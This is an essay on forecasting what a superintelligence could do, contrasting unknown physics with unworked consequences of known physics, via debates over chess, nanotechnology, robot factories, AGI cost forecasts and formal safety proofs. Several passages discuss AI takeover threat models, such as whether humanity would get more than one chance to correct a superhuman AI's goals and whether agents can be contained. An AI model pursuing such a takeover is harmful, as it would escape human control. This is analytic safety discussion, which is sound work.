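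The argument from surprise therefore still holds even if a superintelligence knows no new laws of physics. Consequences of the known laws that humans haven't worked out are enough to make its methods unrecognisable to us, but they can't take it past a limit that those laws really do impose. A plan that depends on the superintelligence failing to think of something is unsafe whether or not it knows new laws, but relying on it being unable to send a signal faster than light is unsafe only if the known laws are wrong.

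### Whether its inventions would look familiar

Sanders comes close to the opposite conclusion in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, where "ANI" means AI that is good at one narrow task. He thinks a superintelligence might refine our physics but would very probably not overturn known laws. Its inventions would have to obey the same laws as ours, so they may look familiar. For example, it would have to get its energy from a source such as sunlight, atomic nuclei or the tides, and carry it to where it was needed. Sanders suspects that any energy technology it built would be one humans had at least considered.

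Sanders takes his evidence from chess. AlphaZero learned the game without human help, yet it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts can follow most of its moves. It also lost 24 of its 1,200 games against Stockfish. He estimates that a grandmaster would reliably beat AlphaZero if it had to start without its queen. He bases this estimate on a rule of thumb about what a pawn is worth in rating points, not on a match.

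His readers offered go as a counterexample. The best go programs play some openings that experts had considered bad, and human players have since adopted them. Yudkowsky replied that a weaker mind is at a greater disadvantage in a more complicated and less well understood domain. He pointed out that no intelligence can beat a short program at tic-tac-toe, while modern Russia could easily conquer the eleventh-century world, and he put chess much closer to tic-tac-toe. Another commenter objected that Russia would bring its factories as well as its knowledge, and that two hundred people with modern knowledge but no equipment might not get far.

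The substitution test shows where Sanders's argument is weak. He may well be right that no new law will matter, but a superintelligence's technology could still be unfamiliar to us. A laser obeys the quantum mechanics that physicists had by the late 1920s, yet an engineer of that time would have found it very strange. The argument works best for energy, because conservation of energy leaves only a short list of sources, which physicists have studied carefully. Even there, it is a better guide to the sources than to the machines that would use them. It works much less well for medicine, materials or computing, where the laws permit far more arrangements than anyone has examined.

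Sanders's post is an excerpt from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which estimates the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The paper multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, with each probability assuming that the earlier steps succeed, and gets 0.4 percent.

Physics matters most in the step with the lowest probability, 16 percent, which is that running an AI will cost less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work. They estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less efficient than brains, and expected hardware to improve by at most a factor of about 100 within 15 years, partly because chips are close to limits set by semiconductor physics. Sanders used to study one of these limits. To change the current through an ordinary transistor tenfold as it switches on, the voltage has to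 change by at least:

(kT/q) ln 10

where q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature this is about 60 millivolts, which makes it hard to run chips at much lower voltages. But it is a limit on transistors in which heat carries electrons over a barrier. Electrons can also tunnel through a barrier, as quantum mechanics allows, and laboratories have built transistors of that kind that do better than 60 millivolts, though they have not replaced the ordinary ones. The limit belongs to a type of device, and an unworked consequence of known physics could get around it.

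Some work has also become cheap without better transistors. GPT-6 Astra's physics calculations cost about $2.33 each, and a typical one would take an expert about a day. Eight hours of work at $25 an hour would cost $200, so the price for this kind of task is already far below the threshold. However, these are well-defined calculations, a long way from nearly all valuable work.

The forecast depends less on physics than it seems to. Even if the three steps about algorithms, learning and running costs were certain, the probabilities of the other seven would multiply to about 10 percent. These concern robots, chip and power production, regulation, delays caused by AI, wars, pandemics and economic depressions. A reader who thinks the forecast is far too low has to argue about those seven steps.

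Arguments against Yudkowsky also use known physical limits. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, jacob_cannell argues that because of tradeoffs between speed, memory and energy, an AI on hardware equivalent to a brain would have much less of an advantage than Yudkowsky expects. One reply was that an AI doesn't have to use equivalent hardware, because its owners can make up for limited efficiency by building more machines and buying more electricity. This reply also uses only known physics, and it seems right as long as energy and chips are affordable.

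### Against arbitrary capabilities

In a debate about nanotechnology on LessWrong, one critic warned against imagining that a superhuman AI could do anything. The critic thinks molecular machines are possible and runs a company that is trying to build them, but objects to the idea that an AI could design them by thought alone and get them right the first time.

Much of the critic's argument is about density functional theory, the popular approximation for calculating how electrons behave. Chemists have developed corrections that account for the weak attractions between neighbouring molecules, so the critic overstates the case in saying that the theory leaves them out. But the corrections are approximate, and according to the critic, most designs for molecular machines depend on those attractions. The critic also reports that simulations of this kind, which take little compute, have made very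 precise predictions that turned out to be wrong in the laboratory. Many published experimental results are unreliable too, and an AI that learned from them instead of from simulations would not know which ones.

A defender of the idea asked the critic to imagine 10,000 of the best engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, who think for a billion years but do no interesting experiments. The defender guessed they would have about a 40 percent chance of success. The critic compared this to asking the same team to work out how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

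The comparison isn't quite fair, because the behaviour of atoms follows from an equation the team has, while nothing the team knows determines the number of fingers. But nobody can solve that equation for most of the cases that matter, and the thought experiment also limits the team's computing power. So the team could in principle solve the problem by thinking, but in practice it may need more data. *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, makes a similar point. It argues that chess is misleading because a chess program can always improve with more computing power, whereas inventing a technology takes knowledge that computing power can't replace.

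Neither side of this debate relies on an undiscovered physical law. They disagree about how many experiments an AI would need and how long those would take. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the testing to be fairly short, while the critic expects it to take years. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the post that started much of the discussion, describes the engineering challenges as extreme and some as possibly insurmountable in practice. An attempt to build a molecular assembler in the 2000s failed.

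*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* also applies a substitution test. It first supposes that Drexler's machines are impossible and replaces them with engineered organisms that build large machines. It then assumes only robot factories that can make more robot factories, which are plainly possible. It argues that any of the three could replace human industry, so the danger doesn't depend on whether Drexler's machines are possible.

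The conclusion survives, but the timing changes a great deal. The post cites an estimate that such factories could double in number every five weeks. Twenty doublings, which turn one factory into about a million, would then take just under two years. One commenter guessed that a machine shop would need about five years to reproduce most of its own equipment, leaving out things such as electronics that it couldn't make. At that rate, twenty doublings would take a century. A superintelligence would presumably do better than a machine shop, but how much better depends on engineering and supplies. Another commenter observed that if a weakly superhuman AI had nothing better than robot factories, people might get two or three chances to correct its goals. The claim that humanity would get only one chance therefore depends more on the technology than the claim that humanity could lose does.

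The warning against assuming arbitrary capabilities applies most to people who appeal to unknown physics. If someone answers every known limit by saying that a superintelligence would find a way around it, no evidence could count against their forecast. A superintelligence might get around some of these limits, but the forecaster has no grounds for saying which.

### Guarantees that assume a physical model

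Some people make the opposite mistake of treating known physics as complete when they want to be certain that a system is safe. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program or a machine will never do a particular thing, but the proof is about a mathematical model and applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. Arbital makes the general point that every game and every computer is part of an extremely complicated real world.

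In a 2003 Belgian election, a computer in a Brussels district gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes. Officials noticed because her total was impossibly high. Investigators could not find a fault in the software. The excess was exactly 2¹², the error that results if one bit in the computer's memory changes from zero to one, and the favoured explanation is that a particle from a cosmic ray changed it. A proof that the program counted correctly would still have been valid, but it would have assumed that the memory keeps what the program stores there, which is very nearly always true.

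The effect of an imperfect model is easy to calculate. Let M be the claim that the model is accurate enough. Then:

P(failure) = P(failure|M) × P(M) + P(failure|not M) × P(not M)

Suppose engineers have proved that a safety system has at most a one in a billion chance of failing if their model is accurate. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that they left a well-understood effect out of the model, and that the system would then have a 1 percent chance of failing. This possible omission adds one in 100,000 to the chance of failure, which is 10,000 times the figure they proved. If there is also a one in a million chance that unknown physics makes the model wrong, with the same 1 percent chance of failure in that case, that adds one in 100 million, or ten times the proved figure.

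With these invented numbers, the risk from unknown physics is enough to refute a claim that the total risk is one in a billion, yet it is a thousand times smaller than the risk from ordinary oversights. The engineers can look for effects they have left out, such as radiation or heat, and test the system under those conditions, but they can't test it against a law that nobody has stated. Two possible laws might also call for opposite precautions, so unknown physics gives the engineers no specific precaution to take. They can still use several protections that don't all rest on the same assumptions, watch for behaviour that the model doesn't predict, and avoid irreversible decisions. These measures are worth taking anyway, because they also protect against the oversights.

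Such proofs are still useful. In the example, the system has only about one chance in 100,000 of failing, which may be much lower than the chance for a system without a proof. The engineers just need to report that figure instead of one in a billion.

For some purposes, only what happens inside a formal model matters. According to *Strong uncontainability*, no agent we can imagine is uncontainable in a formal game of tic-tac-toe, because the game has no unknown rules. It also argues that for most real-world problems, people in the tenth century could not have verified the best solutions available today. A proof about tic-tac-toe would hold for any superintelligence, but it would not cover anything the superintelligence did outside the game.

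### A rule for both sides

Yudkowsky and Soares, Sanders, and the critics on LessWrong could all agree that forecasts should be based on known physics, with a stated margin for surprises but no detailed guesses about what those surprises would be.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a superintelligence would make fusion power cheap within ten years of being built. She bases this on what physicists know about fusion and her guesses about how fast the experiments could go. She might add that unknown physics could move the figure by one percentage point in either direction. She should give a second, much larger margin, perhaps 20 points, for consequences of known physics that no one has worked out, such as a better way to confine the hot gas. If she gives one margin for both, her readers can't tell whether she expects new laws or better engineering.

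The margin for unknown physics should depend on the forecast. It can be tiny for a forecast about a machine that works under conditions physicists have tested thoroughly. It should be larger for a claim that something is impossible, since upper bounds on what can be done are less secure than lower bounds. Nobody can calculate the margin exactly, but stating a number lets others object that it is too big or too small, which they can't do if the forecaster only says that a superintelligence might surprise us.

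Keeping the margin for unknown physics free of detail is harder, because a detailed story is more interesting than a number. Someone who sets aside 1 percent for unknown physics and then describes faster-than-light spacecraft has given the whole 1 percent to one of very many possible laws. Forethought handles this better in its list of dangers from new technology, which names several specific ones and ends with "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated", without describing them.

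Under the rule, Sanders would have to accept that inventions based on familiar laws may look very unfamiliar, and the critics would have to accept that not knowing how to build something is weak evidence that a superintelligence couldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares could not use the possibility of surprise to support any particular story about how humanity loses, but they mostly don't do this, so they could keep nearly all of their argument.

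The margin can also shrink if an experiment establishes a new law, because forecasters can then add that law to known physics and calculate what it allows.
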